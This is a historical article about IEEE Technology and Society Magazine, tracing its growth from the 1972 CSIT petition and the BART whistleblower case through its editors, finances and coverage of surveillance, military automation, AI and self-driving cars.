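# IEEE Technology and Society Magazine: history, editors and coverage of AI and automation

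## From a petition to a magazine, 1972 to 1982

*IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* is a quarterly about the effects of technology on society and the duties of the engineers who build it. The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) publishes it. SSIT is one of the technical societies within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes journals, sets standards and is the largest engineering society in the world. SSIT itself is small. In *Review of Engineers for Change*, Unger (2013), a Columbia University professor and one of SSIT's founders, put its membership at about 2,000, down from over 4,000 in 1987. *Notes for a History of the IEEE Society* (Stephan, 2006) points out that engineers usually join IEEE for reasons other than SSIT. The society's members come from many specialities, including some outside engineering.

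The magazine publishes peer-reviewed articles alongside columns, commentaries, interviews and book reviews. Most of the peer-reviewed articles require a subscription, although SSIT members get full digital access, according to IEEE SSIT's *Technology and Society Magazine* page. Most of the columns are free to read. The editor-in-chief is an unpaid volunteer, usually an academic, who serves a three-year term, renewable once, with help from a professional managing editor, according to a job notice in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016). Eleven people had held the post over 42 volumes by the end of 2023, according to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* (2023), an editorial in SSIT's newer research journal.

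### The petition

Unger recalls three things that upset engineers in the 1960s and 1970s: the Vietnam War and weapons of mass destruction, pollution and nuclear energy, and managers who overrode engineers' judgment on safety, usually to save money in the short term. Some of these engineers formed a Committee on Social Responsibility in Engineering. According to Unger, after a few years it turned into an official IEEE body, the Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT), which became SSIT a decade later.

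The official route was a petition, and the records disagree about how many people signed it. In the first issue of the committee's newsletter, Pessah (1972), in *From the editor*, wrote that over 400 IEEE members had signed. Kaufman (1977), in *A brief sketch of CSIT's history*, put the number at more than 600 and dated the petition to February 1972. Both figures could be right, since signatures may have kept coming in after the first count, but neither writer explains the difference. According to Kaufman, the signers wanted a professional group that would promote "a sensitivity to the impact of their technology on society" and find ways to predict and evaluate that impact.

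Sources also differ on when the committee was founded. IEEE SSIT's history page gives 1971. Clinton Andrews, then SSIT's president, wrote in a March 2022 column that IEEE's Technical Activities Board voted to create the committee on 24 June 1972. The later date fits the other sources better. It is four months after Kaufman's date for the petition, and in December 1972 Pessah still called the group an ad hoc committee and the newest result of IEEE's efforts in this area.

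Those efforts were part of a wider change. IEEE had been a technical association, but in 1972 its members voted by more than 80 percent to add professional activities to its constitution, as IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* recounts. Pessah presented the newsletter as part of the same movement. He promised a forum for engineers and for experts in law, economics and the social sciences, and conceded that this might depart from the traditional role of a technical organization. The subjects he listed for the coming months were electronic warfare, environmental pollution, urban crime, communication and transportation, electronic surveillance, government and private data banks, and engineering and health. Electronic warfare, surveillance and data banks concerned the members' own field, electronics and computers.

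### The BART case

The newsletter's first large dispute about the safety of an automated system was over Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco with 34 stations, 75 miles of track and a top speed of 80 miles an hour. It was to run under automatic train control, in which electronics detect where the trains are and send them speed commands. A consortium of three engineering firms directed the construction, and in 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract for the control system.

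Unger told the story in *The BART case* (1973), a three-page article in the newsletter's fourth issue, and later reprinted it with a sequel, now available as *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Those are the names of three BART employees who came to doubt the control system, each from a different position:

- Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, began writing memorandums to his superiors in 1969. He thought that neither BART nor the consortium had an organization capable of overseeing the system's development. He predicted that in full operation it would fail every three and a half hours on average, stopping a train each time.
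- Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang, saw the computers fail in one simulator test after another. Testing began in June 1971 and the first success came four months later, according to Konstantis and Tsakalakis (2024), in *Integrating perspectives from engineering ethics into the study of technology*, who draw on newspaper reports of the time.
- Bruder, an electrical engineer on the construction side, objected to the "unprofessional" supervision of the installation and testing of control equipment, and to opening dates that he considered unrealistic.

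Their managers gave vague replies and warned them not to become troublemakers. Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who circulated a report to the other directors. The controversy reached the newspapers. In February 1972 the board voted ten to two to back management, and within days BART identified the three engineers and dismissed them without written reasons. Hjortsvang told Friedlander, a writer for *IEEE Spectrum*, that the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. BART's managers also accused them of leaking a critical report to the press. Hjortsvang denied it and said that publicity was the worst thing that could have happened to their proposals.

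BART opened in September 1972, almost three years late. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a train overran the station at Fremont and several passengers were hurt. A small electronic fault caused the accident. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* traces it to a crystal oscillator in the automatic speed control, while Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* describes a short circuit in a transistor that corrupted a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed.

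In the published accounts, none of the three had warned of that particular fault. They had complained more broadly that the people in charge were not set up to find such faults or act on them. Later inquiries mostly supported this complaint. A panel of three distinguished engineers, working for the California State Senate, judged the engineering of the control system to be below par. Federal investigators at the NTSB went further. Their *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* recommended that transit builders stop relying on the "fail-safe" concept, the idea that equipment can be designed so that any failure leaves it in a safe state, and instead manage safety as an organized discipline across the whole system. Hjortsvang had been asking for something fairly close to this.

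When BART installed a $1.3 million backup for its train protection equipment, Westinghouse insisted that the addition was unnecessary, IEEE Spectrum reported. The problems continued after the dispute, and in 1978 an engineer was still writing about how to make the controls more dependable (Turner, *Reliability Improvement of BART Train Control*).

The safety story was already known when the newsletter took up the case in September 1973. The crash was eleven months old, and *IEEE Spectrum* had already run five articles on BART. Unger wrote about what had happened to the three engineers who gave the warning, which the official reports had left out. He argued that they had lost their jobs for acting as the engineers' codes of ethics required, and that the profession needed an institution to protect engineers who did the same in future. In the next issue, he pointed out in *A proposal to support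 the ethical engineer* (1973) that an engineer in this position risked blacklisting and the loss of a pension as well as dismissal.

CSIT then pressed IEEE to act, passing a resolution on 25 March 1974 by sixteen votes to none. The text appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. CSIT called on IEEE to set up a permanent system for supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy, which could include mediation, investigation, litigation and public condemnation of employers. It also called on IEEE to intervene for the three BART engineers without waiting for that system. Roy Anderson, a contributor to the newsletter, had investigated BART for the California Society of Professional Engineers, which at first helped the three and then dropped out. In *Ethical professionals without support* (1974), he concluded that engineering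 societies as they stood probably could not protect such people.

In January 1975, IEEE's lawyers filed an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from an outside party with an interest in the legal question, in the engineers' $885,000 lawsuit against BART. They took no position on the facts. They asked the court to hold that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety, so that dismissing an engineer for doing so is a breach of contract. Such a ruling would have mattered well beyond railways, but the engineers settled soon afterwards, for a reported $75,000, so no court ruled on the argument.

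*IEEE Spectrum*'s history credits the brief with producing the settlement. The timing fits, but Unger's longer account gives the engineers other reasons to accept: they were short of money, they could not be sure of winning, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to BART's management that they were behind Helix's intervention. Unger's own role may also have shaped his account, since he led CSIT's work on the case. He wrote the 1973 article from more than 40 documents, without interviewing the participants. He sent three letters to BART managers and got one reply, a refusal to explain. For the management's view, he refers readers to *Divided Loyalties*, a 1980 book by Robert Anderson and three co-authors.

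The first half of the resolution took longer. In September 1976, CSIT decided to investigate further cases itself, using the BART brief as a model, according to *Help for the ethical engineer in trouble* (1977). In 1978 IEEE created a Member Conduct Committee, which could discipline members who broke the code of ethics and support members who suffered for keeping it. (IEEE ended most of that support in the late 1990s.) The committee's first case also involved a computer system that public safety depended on. Virginia Edgerton had lost her job after warning that a new police dispatch system would degrade New York City's emergency service. Unger, Kaufman and R. Jeffrey Bogumil investigated for CSIT and found her conduct fully justified, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Virginia Edgerton*.

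In early 1976, the proposals attached to IEEE CSIT's minutes already included an award for the BART three. In 1978 they became the first winners of CSIT's Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest, receiving a certificate and $750 each. Edgerton won the second, in 1979. The prize, now called the Carl Barus Award, goes to those who protect the public at risk to their own careers. Barus chaired SSIT's awards committee in the late 1980s and checked each candidate's story carefully, because the winners were by definition involved in a controversy. IEEE SSIT's *Barus Award & Recipients* lists only twelve awards between 1978 and 2018. The last, like the first, concerned vehicle safety, and went to Philip Koopman for uncovering defects in car software.

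### From newsletter to magazine

IEEE CSIT had published sixteen issues of the *CSIT Newsletter* by December 1976. The next issue, in March 1977, was titled *Technology and Society*. Frank Kotasek, a Sperry Rand engineer and one of the committee's leaders, explained that CSIT had voted on the name and on a new editor the previous November, after holding a contest inviting readers to suggest names (Kotasek (1977), in *Editorial*). He thought the new title described the contents more accurately.

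CSIT spent the following year or two trying to have the newsletter promoted to a magazine. IEEE's Publications Board objected that recent issues had been late and that there were too few technical articles, according to *News, notes and comments* (1979). Volunteers could fix the lateness with effort, but the objection about technical articles conflicted with the newsletter's purpose, since Pessah had set out in 1972 to print what technical journals did not.

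The magazine got through because of a larger plan to turn the committee into a full IEEE society. CSIT circulated a second membership petition in 1980, and IEEE's Executive Committee approved the society on 12 January 1981, subject to three conditions. *News, notes, and comments* (1981) lists them: CSIT had to submit a satisfactory constitution within six months, the new society's field of interest and procedures must not conflict with the roles of other parts of IEEE, and the field had to include the history of the societal aspects of electrical technology. CSIT expected no trouble meeting them. The plan was still open to debate, and the same issue carried a letter about it from Adolph Ackerman (1981, in *Letters to the editor*). Final approval came on 6 June, and Bogumil (1981), in *Social implications of technology*, called it the culmination of many years' effort.

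Bogumil also wrote the newsletter's farewell, which he subtitled "a eulogy". The Publications Board had faulted the committee's volunteers for lateness, but they published 36 issues, only one short of a full quarterly run, according to Bogumil's *The committee on social implications of technology of the IEEE TAB* (1981).

The first issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* is dated March 1982, although SSIT's 2023 editorial puts the start in January. Numbering restarted at volume 1, issue 1. The issue opened with Bogumil's *The Society on Social Implications of Technology* (1982), an article on the new society's focus and organization. The magazine was meant to serve the society's purpose, which was still recognizably the one in the 1972 petition, with the addition that IEEE had required. When SSIT advertised for an editor in 2016, it described the magazine's scope as the environmental,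 health and safety implications of technology, engineering ethics, public policy, the social issues raised by energy, information technology and telecommunications, and the history of electrotechnology.

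## Editors, disputes and early writing on automation, 1982 to 2011

Norman Balabanian, an electrical engineer at Syracuse University, was editing the newsletter by 1980 and stayed on when it became a magazine. The author's note to his *Presumed neutrality of technology* (1980) describes him as the current editor. The end of his term is approximate, because a planning paper in IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2010) equates the "Balabanian era" with roughly volumes 1 to 8, which would mean 1982 to 1989.

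The editors of the 1990s are harder to date. IEEE SSIT reserves its collection of board minutes from 1972 to 2013 for members, though several sets from 2006 onward are public. In September 2006 the board wanted a former editor on the search committee for the next editor, and members suggested Bob Whelchel and Ron Kline, according to IEEE SSIT's *Minutes of the meeting of the Board of Governors* (2006). The two presumably served after Balabanian, but the minutes don't include their dates or order. Leon Zelby is also linked with the post, but he does not appear in the public board papers of 2006, 2010 and 2011. SSIT counts eleven editors up to 2023, so other names may be missing too.

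The editors' dates are more certain from Joseph Herkert of North Carolina State University onward. He was editor throughout 2006, and the board expected December 2007 to be his last issue. If the current limit of two three-year terms already applied, he started no earlier than 2002. Keith Miller, a computer scientist who writes about ethics, succeeded him. Miller's *Editorials and Columns* lists five editorials for the magazine, dated from summer 2008 to winter 2010. The board chose the next editor in July 2011, so Miller probably stayed through that year.

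### A critical magazine inside IEEE

Terri Bookman, the magazine's managing editor, wrote a ten-page history, *Controversy and achievement* (2006), for its 25th volume. According to Bookman, the magazine's aims were straightforward, but some of its early years were full of "considerable ferment".

Part of the tension came from SSIT's position within IEEE, which had required it not to conflict with other IEEE bodies. Most of those bodies exist to advance a particular technology, while SSIT exists to examine how technologies affect people. Stephan writes that some people saw a "basic philosophical difference" between SSIT and the other societies.

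In a 1980 essay, Balabanian challenged the common view that technology is a neutral tool, good or bad only according to how people use it. Under that view, an engineer can design a system and leave its consequences to the customer. If Balabanian was right, some of those consequences follow from the design itself, and the engineer shares responsibility for them.

Readers of IEEE periodicals could react fiercely to this kind of subject. In 1969, a dispute over social and political content in *IEEE Spectrum*, the association's main magazine, brought many letters about J. J. G. McCue, a physicist and IEEE volunteer. According to *IEEE Spectrum*, one correspondent had asked his congressman to have McCue tried for treason. The dispute predated SSIT, but the same association, with many of the same members, later published Balabanian's magazine.

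In July 2011, three decades after SSIT's founding, its board debated leaving IEEE altogether, according to IEEE SSIT's *Board of Governors Meeting* (2011). Stephen Unger, who had led the BART campaign in the 1970s, argued that membership was expensive and that IEEE heavily restricted what SSIT could do and what positions it could take. Lewis Terman, IEEE's president in 2008, argued for staying. Others pointed out that independent advocacy organizations already existed. The board took no action, preferring to see how a new IEEE membership scheme worked out. In his 2022 president's column for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Clinton Andrews looked back on this kind of friction with some pride, borrowing the civil rights leader John Lewis's phrase "good trouble" to describe how SSIT members had pushed IEEE on ethics, transparency, sustainability and global equity.

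By 2006 the magazine had also become respectable. Bookman counted more than a dozen awards for editorial excellence over the previous two decades and called it a "prestigious archival journal", one that libraries keep as a permanent record. She was describing her own work, but outsiders had given the awards. IEEE SSIT's minutes for April 2006 record that three came in December 2005 from the Society for Technical Communication, a professional body for technical writers and editors. Such awards are good evidence that the magazine was well written and well produced, but weaker evidence that engineers or policymakers acted on what they read in it.

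### Office machines, missile defense and face recognition

Thomas Whalen, who taught quantitative methods at Georgia State University, wrote one of the magazine's early articles on automation, a history titled *Office Technology and Socio-Economic Change 1870-1955* (Whalen, 1983). He started from the widely shared observation that computers were transforming office work, then described an earlier transformation from 1870 to 1929 and the relative stability that followed until the computer arrived.

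Whalen mainly argued that information technology and its social and economic surroundings change each other, so he covered marginal and failed inventions as well as successful ones. A history of only successful machines can make the outcome look inevitable. Including failures helps show what else mattered, such as whether businesses had a use for a machine at the time. IEEE indexes the article under "sociotechnical systems", which are systems whose behavior depends on people, rules and machines together.

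Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). The report covered the workplace of about 45 million Americans and found that computers and new communication systems were fundamentally changing employment patterns and the skills that jobs required. This bore out Whalen's premise that a second great change was under way. No clear period of calm has followed, as it did after the first change, because personal computers, office networks, the web and smartphones arrived in quick succession. Whalen's history has therefore proved more reliable on how offices change than on when the change stops.

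Computers in weapons raised a harder question, which was whether anyone could trust software that nobody could fully test. In the early 1980s President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that became known as "Star Wars". David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted extensively on American defense projects, joined a government panel on the computing it would need. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter, later published as Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Unlike many opponents of SDI, he did not object on moral or political grounds, as Wordyard (2007) notes. His case was technical, and went roughly as follows:

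1. Software differs from a bridge or an amplifier, where a small error usually has a small effect. A program can be in an enormous number of states, and one wrong detail can make it fail completely.
2. Engineers make large programs dependable by using them, finding the errors and correcting them over a long period.
3. SDI's software would have to track and attack targets whose behavior its designers could not know in advance, on a network of computers that might itself be under attack.
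4. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war, and a war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair it.
5. So even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good grounds for relying on it.

Parnas also considered whether artificial intelligence could help. The leading method at the time was to write programs as collections of rules, adding a new rule whenever the existing ones did not handle a case. He thought this produced programs whose behavior was poorly understood and hard to predict, which made them unsuitable for a missile shield.

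Later in 1985, the panel Parnas had left concluded that the software was feasible if the system consisted of loosely coordinated parts, so that no single program had to control the whole battle. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view, finding a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed that finding among the critics' "incorrect assertions".

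The magazine returned to the dispute after the Cold War. Bowyer (2002), a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, turned it into a teaching module for students finishing degrees in computer science and engineering. He began with Parnas's resignation and his claim that trustworthy SDI software was impossible in principle. A short video clip helped students understand the context. Bowyer thought students with some programming experience would more easily appreciate how hard testing and debugging are. He also wrote because the United States was again planning a national missile defense.

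BART's engineers could watch the control system fail in tests, whereas the first full test of SDI, the case Bowyer chose, would have been a nuclear attack. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so events have not settled the argument. The much smaller system it began installing in 2004 was designed to stop a handful of missiles, so it neither refutes nor confirms what Parnas wrote about a massive attack.

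Bowyer's other major article for the magazine, published in 2004, was about surveillance cameras that recognize faces. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, supporters saw the technology as a powerful tool for national security, while opponents feared an Orwellian loss of privacy. Bowyer argued that the technical and social questions had to be considered together. A system's error rate, for instance, affects both how much security it provides and how many innocent people it troubles. The article won an award, which the SSIT board noted in April 2006. Face recognition has since become far more accurate and is now used in phones, airports and police work. Greater accuracy addresses the objection that the systems do not work, but it strengthens the objection about privacy, because a camera that reliably recognizes everyone threatens privacy more than one that often fails.

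### Money and labor

The magazine had modest resources. In September 2006 SSIT had 2,142 members and a net worth of about $300,000. Stephan, its treasurer and historian, told the board that membership was "about as high as it ever has been". That is hard to reconcile with Unger's figure of over 4,000 in 1987, and neither of them explains the difference.

SSIT's immediate problem was IEEE's accounting. IEEE had begun to charge every society about $75,000 for shared services, regardless of size, while distributing income from periodicals according to use. Both practices hurt small societies. Stephan reported that IEEE's administrative charges now exceeded all the dues SSIT collected. In April the board raised dues by $2, to $26, knowing that with about 2,000 members this would make little difference. By June it faced a 2007 budget deficit of $108,000, according to SSIT's minutes for that month.

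The forecasts turned out to be too gloomy, at least at first. The accounts in the 2010 board papers, in thousands of dollars, look like this:

| Year | Magazine income | Magazine costs | Administration | SSIT's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 186.4 | 131.4 | 72.9 | +36.5 |
| 2005 | 185.0 | 125.0 | 85.3 | +11.5 |
| 2006 | 204.3 | 122.0 | 98.8 | +50.8 |
| 2007 | 193.8 | 131.6 | 149.9 | +10.9 |
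| 2008 | 155.8 | 143.3 | 85.8 | −182.2 |
| 2009 | 160.6 | 123.3 | 85.6 | +90.6 |
| 2010 (budget) | 150.9 | 129.6 | 85.4 | −42.4 |

The magazine covered its direct costs every year, but SSIT's overhead and the financial markets endangered it. Investment losses made up about $143,000 of the 2008 deficit, and 2007 would also have ended in deficit without investment gains. The magazine's own margin also shrank, from $82,000 in 2006 to a budgeted $21,000 in 2010. SSIT lost 573 non-student members between 2008 and 2009. In 2010 it e-mailed free or half-price offers to more than 45,000 people and gained 215 members.

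A committee that included Whelchel drew up a plan in case the magazine's budget fell. The magazine then cost about $127,000 a year to produce. With a budget above $110,000, SSIT would keep it much as it was. Between $70,000 and $110,000, it would return to something like Balabanian's magazine, with plainer pages and fewer pictures, which the committee called "not junk". Between $30,000 and $70,000, the plainer version would appear online only. Below $30,000, the committee's flowchart ended with "Terminate T&S". The committee meant the thresholds as guidance, and SSIT never terminated the magazine. By July 2011 the board was planning to stop printing from 2013, which it expected to save about $31,000 a year.

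Much of the magazine's cost went on work that a volunteer could not do properly alone. The editor-in-chief chose the contents, and Bookman, on an annual contract, did most of the rest. She edited the articles, checked proofs, found pictures on a budget of about $2,000 an issue and, where necessary, rewrote entire articles. The committee feared that a cheaper system would push much of this work back onto the editor-in-chief. Authors submitted only 30 papers for regular issues in 2005, for a magazine of 224 inside pages a year. There was a healthy backlog, but with so few submissions the editor-in-chief depended heavily on special issues, for which guest editors found the authors. In 2006 the board approved two, on fourth-generation wireless communications and on engineering and volunteerism.

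### Looking beyond North America

IEEE also thought the magazine was too North American. After a five-year review, its periodicals committee told SSIT to find an editorial board member and a second associate editor from IEEE's regions 8 to 10, which cover Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. The board had done neither by June 2006. That September, Katina Michael of the University of Wollongong in Australia joined SSIT's publications committee, which oversees the magazine.

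Miller therefore took over a magazine that was already under pressure to find more people abroad. There were signs of progress during his term. In 2010 the magazine ran a section, co-edited by Michael, on uberveillance, or surveillance through devices on or inside the body, and SSIT held its annual symposium in Australia. It is less clear how much of this was Miller's doing, since the board papers of 2010 and 2011 do not count authors by country or describe any effort by him to recruit them. SSIT was also expanding abroad by then, with new chapters forming in Mexico, Argentina, Italy and France. In July 2011 the board unanimously elected Michael as the next editor.

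## Katina Michael's editorship: surveillance, robots and military machines, 2012 to 2017

Katina Michael edited the magazine for two three-year terms, from January 2012 to December 2017, according to IEEE SSIT. Before becoming an academic, she worked for Nortel Networks, Andersen Consulting and the Otis Elevator Company, according to IEEE.tv's *Katina Michael*. When she took over the magazine, she was at the University of Wollongong, studying technologies that identify and locate people, including microchips under the skin. She later moved to Arizona State University and became founding editor of SSIT's research journal, *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*.

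### Surveillance from inside the body

She is closely associated with uberveillance, surveillance by devices in or on the body, which the magazine had covered in 2010. Her regular co-author M. G. Michael coined the word. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book the two edited in 2014, he recalls a guest lecture he gave at Wollongong in May 2006. One of Katina Michael's research students asked him where all this surveillance was heading, and the word came out of that discussion.

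*Toward a state of Überveillance* (Michael and Michael, 2010), the introduction to the 2010 section, started from an older idea, dataveillance. Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, had coined the term in the 1980s for monitoring people through the records they leave behind. A bank or phone company can monitor a customer only when the customer does something it records. An implant would be on all the time, and its wearer could not leave it at home. The Michaels thought that even constant monitoring would not amount to knowledge. A chip might show that a woman goes to a clinic every day without showing whether she is a patient or a nurse, and whoever held the data could misread or alter it.

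Clarke also wrote for the section. In *What is Uberveillance?* he argued that marketers had promoted monitoring technology for all kinds of purposes, but he put much of the blame on governments, which had set aside their doubts and let their agencies pay for it.

Brian Martin, a social scientist at Wollongong, was more interested in how opponents of surveillance could win. In *Opposing surveillance*, a workshop paper that the magazine reprinted in the 2010 section, Martin (2007) identified five ways organizations calm people down about surveillance. They hide it, discredit its targets, offer innocent explanations, steer complaints into official channels, and intimidate or reward the people involved. He was especially doubtful about official channels. Australia's Privacy Commissioner could only apply existing law, so the commissioner had to accept each new kind of database matching that the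 law allowed. Martin thought campaigners should concentrate on public concern and not put too much energy into promoting laws, which governments can easily reverse. Clarke wanted regulation as one of several protections that reinforce each other.

Clarke agreed with the Michaels about the danger but had reservations about some of the arguments people used. In an interview (Michael and Clarke, 2014), he said he felt uncomfortable when people brought in "666" symbolism from the Book of Revelation. He preferred evidence about the physical world to "ascientific assertions", and doubted that religious imagery persuaded many of the uncommitted. He was also careful not to dismiss predictions about implants. In the early 1990s, a journal editor had thought Clarke's passage about putting chips in people was alarmist, and Clarke had to argue to keep it. By his account, the first human implant came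 in 1998.

A simpler objection is that a tracking device doesn't need to go under the skin. M. G. Michael (2014) granted that there was "robust disagreement" over when or how uberveillance would arrive, but thought most people in the debate expected it soon. Two years later, in *The Paradox of the Uberveillance Equation*, he replied to those who still thought it distant that dozens of companies now made implantable tags and that there was already "a subculture of implantees". But phones have since done most of the tracking that he expected implants to do. This weakens the forecast about implants more than the argument about surveillance, because a phone is also nearly always on and with its owner, and its data are just as easy to misread.

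### Redesign and review

In March 2015 IEEE asked SSIT for data for another five-year review of the magazine. Michael, Bookman, Herkert and three others defended a report of about 50 pages before the reviewing committee. Michael published the main results that December in an editorial in the magazine, now online as *Reflecting on the Contribution of T&S Magazine to the IEEE* (2017).

By then she had redesigned the magazine and moved submissions to ScholarOne, IEEE's standard online manuscript system. She expected much faster decisions from 2016, provided that reviewers did their part. She also made more room for unrefereed writing: opinion pieces, interviews, commentaries, "Leading Edge" columns on new technology and a closing column called "Last Word". The magazine ran themed sections on subjects such as smart grids, collective action and sustainability, and a paper that suited one could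 be published ahead of others in the queue. The board's 2011 plan to stop printing from 2013 was evidently not carried out, since Michael reminded readers that they could still get the magazine on paper.

Between March 2010 and July 2015 the magazine published 272 items, including 131 refereed articles and 35 book reviews. Miller was editor for nearly two of those years. Authors in the United States made up 37 percent of the total, those in Europe, Africa and the Middle East 30 percent, those in Asia and the Pacific 26 percent and those in Canada 4 percent. Michael credited Miller with leading the effort to bring in more authors from abroad, but the board papers of his time contain no mention of this. She gave no earlier figures for comparison, and the combined figure for Europe, Africa and the Middle East doesn't show how many authors were African. She still wanted more members from Africa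 and South America.

Readers downloaded 48,000 papers in 2014, which ranked the magazine about 150th among 338 IEEE publications. Its impact factor had reached 0.56, the highest in five years. The standard impact factor is the number of citations in one year to anything a journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years.

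A few citations could change this number noticeably because the magazine published so few papers. Michael put its output at 24 to 28 refereed papers a year, or about 50 in two years. If the denominator included only those papers, 0.56 means roughly 30 citations in a year, and ten more would have raised it to about 0.75. Michael was pleased to be ahead of *Information Technology & People* at 0.530 and *Ethics and Information Technology* at 0.520, but by the same estimate those leads amounted to about two citations each.

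Her comparison with *IEEE Spectrum* is more useful because it shows that impact factors don't measure readership. *Spectrum* goes to several hundred thousand IEEE members, but its impact factor was only 0.22. Engineers read it but seldom write papers that cite it. If an engineer changed a design after reading Michael's magazine, its impact factor would not have reflected that either. Download counts are a slightly better measure of readership, but they don't distinguish engineers making decisions from students writing essays, and they miss anyone reading on paper.

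The list of contributors is slightly better evidence that the magazine had connections outside universities. It included employees of Google, IBM, Siemens, Toshiba, the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner, the military academy at West Point and the American Civil Liberties Union. Their writing for the magazine does not show that they acted on what it published.

### From wiretaps to military robots

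Michael's first issue as editor had a section on national security technologies. Bronitt and Michael (2012) introduced it in *Human rights, regulation, and national security* with the old complaint that technology changes faster than the law. They thought the law did restrain technology, but only partly. Street cameras, telephone interception and cheap recording devices, some small enough to wear unnoticed, were giving states and companies more power to intrude on people's lives. A section on privacy followed at the end of the year.

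Six months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much telephone and internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Bronitt and Michael had been right to worry about interception, but the subject became a public scandal only when an insider leaked documents, much as Martin's account of exposure would suggest.

In 2013 Michael predicted that Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection, would cause a social revolution (Hayes and Michael (2013), in *Are We Ready to Live In An Uberveillance Society?*). But Google stopped selling it to the public in early 2015.

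The September 2015 issue was about Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. After the Second World War, Wiener refused to work on projects that might contribute to weapons or to take money from the Defense Department. In the 1950s, American work in his field was centered in two military-funded laboratories, and he watched from outside. CSIT's founders had wanted to protect engineers who acted on their consciences, and Wiener was an early example of someone who suffered for doing so, though he lost influence rather than his job. In June 2017 the magazine published papers from a conference in his honor. The magazine's *Thinking Machines in the Physical World* (2017) lists the dangers he saw in smart machines, among them dehumanization, constant time pressure and the loss of jobs to robots.

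The March 2016 issue covered surveillance through toys. One article, *Smart Toys that are the Stuff of Nightmares*, opened with Hello Barbie, a doll that some children had wanted for Christmas in 2015 (IEEE SSIT's archive). The doll recorded what a child said and sent it to a company's servers, which selected a reply. The issue's broader theme was that personal data is a commodity, so the companies that profit from it have a strong incentive to hide what they do (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Past Issues*). A child talking to a doll may be too young to understand that a company is collecting the data. In February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned a similar doll, My Friend Cayla, as an illegal surveillance device.

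The December 2016 issue covered the unintended consequences of artificial intelligence. For the cover, the magazine asked strangers on the Sapphire Coast of Australia what they thought the unintended consequences of technology were, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Unintended Consequences of Technology* (2016). In the guest editorial, *Unintended Consequences of Living with AI*, Pringle, Michael and Michael (2016) were impatient with inventors who say that nobody can know how people will use a new technology. They argued that some effects are easy enough to foresee, and that some people in AI and robotics dismiss them anyway. For example, an app designed to keep users coming back will probably hook some of them.

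Another article in the issue dealt with a harder case, in which the makers really don't know. It borrowed the writer James Barrat's distinction between "designed" systems, whose programming people can read, and "evolved" ones, whose behavior emerges from a process such as training. Ethical standards are difficult to write for an evolved system because nobody can inspect it line by line. This was one difficulty among several in 2016, but it applies to all the leading AI systems of 2026 because they are all produced by training.

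Military machines interested Michael from the start. In *Social implications of technology*, Stephan, Michael and colleagues (2012) forecast that military technology might become more autonomous, with good and bad consequences. In September 2016 Marc Canellas wrote in the magazine that autonomous weapons "are already here" and called for a common language for regulating them. Definitions matter because some ships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. A ban that defined "autonomous weapon" broadly would cover those guns, while one that defined it narrowly might cover nothing that anybody plans to build. United Nations talks, which began in 2014, were stuck for years on this question of definition. The March 2017 issue was about military robots, and its opening emphasized how quickly machines from science fiction had reached the military market.

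### Who answers for a self-driving car

The June 2017 issue also carried one of the period's most practical articles on automation, *Self-Driving Cars*, by Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017). Herkert and Miller had both edited the magazine. The three thought that writers on the ethics of these cars spent too much time on rare dilemmas, such as whom a car should hit if it must hit someone. They asked what the engineers who design the cars owe the public.

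They began with Richard De George's 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose rear fuel tank could endanger people in a collision. De George argued that engineers must meet the safety standards of their time and that customers are entitled to know how safe a car is. But he didn't think engineers should generally have to challenge their managers, especially at the risk of their careers. He thought correcting a dangerous design was mainly a job for regulators. On this view, the three BART engineers had done more than duty required.

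Borenstein and his co-authors disagreed, and pointed out that the Pinto had met the standards of its time. They also thought that self-driving cars made De George's position harder to defend. The Pinto had a known fault in one part. A self-driving car has something like 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet, and its behavior depends on sensors, other cars, pedestrians and its own passengers. Standards for such a system were arriving slowly, and engineers' codes of ethics offered little specific guidance. So the authors turned to "the Rules", five principles on responsibility for computing that Miller had championed:

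- People who design, develop or deploy a system are responsible for its foreseeable effects. Designers therefore have to think about how people will really use a car, including ways they did not intend.
- Nobody's responsibility shrinks because more people are involved. An engineer on a team of hundreds cannot claim only a small fraction of it.
- People who knowingly use a system are responsible for that use. This is awkward for passengers, who may not know when or how to intervene.
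- Designers must make a reasonable effort to consider the whole socio-technical system, from cyclists to regulators.
- Nobody should deceive users about the system or its effects, even when competitors are advertising their cars as nearly free of risk.

Their main example was the first reported death in a self-driving car, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck turning across its path. Tesla replied that Autopilot improved safety when the driver kept watch. The authors accepted that this response was arguably consistent with several of the Rules, but thought people were likely to trust such a system too much and stop watching.

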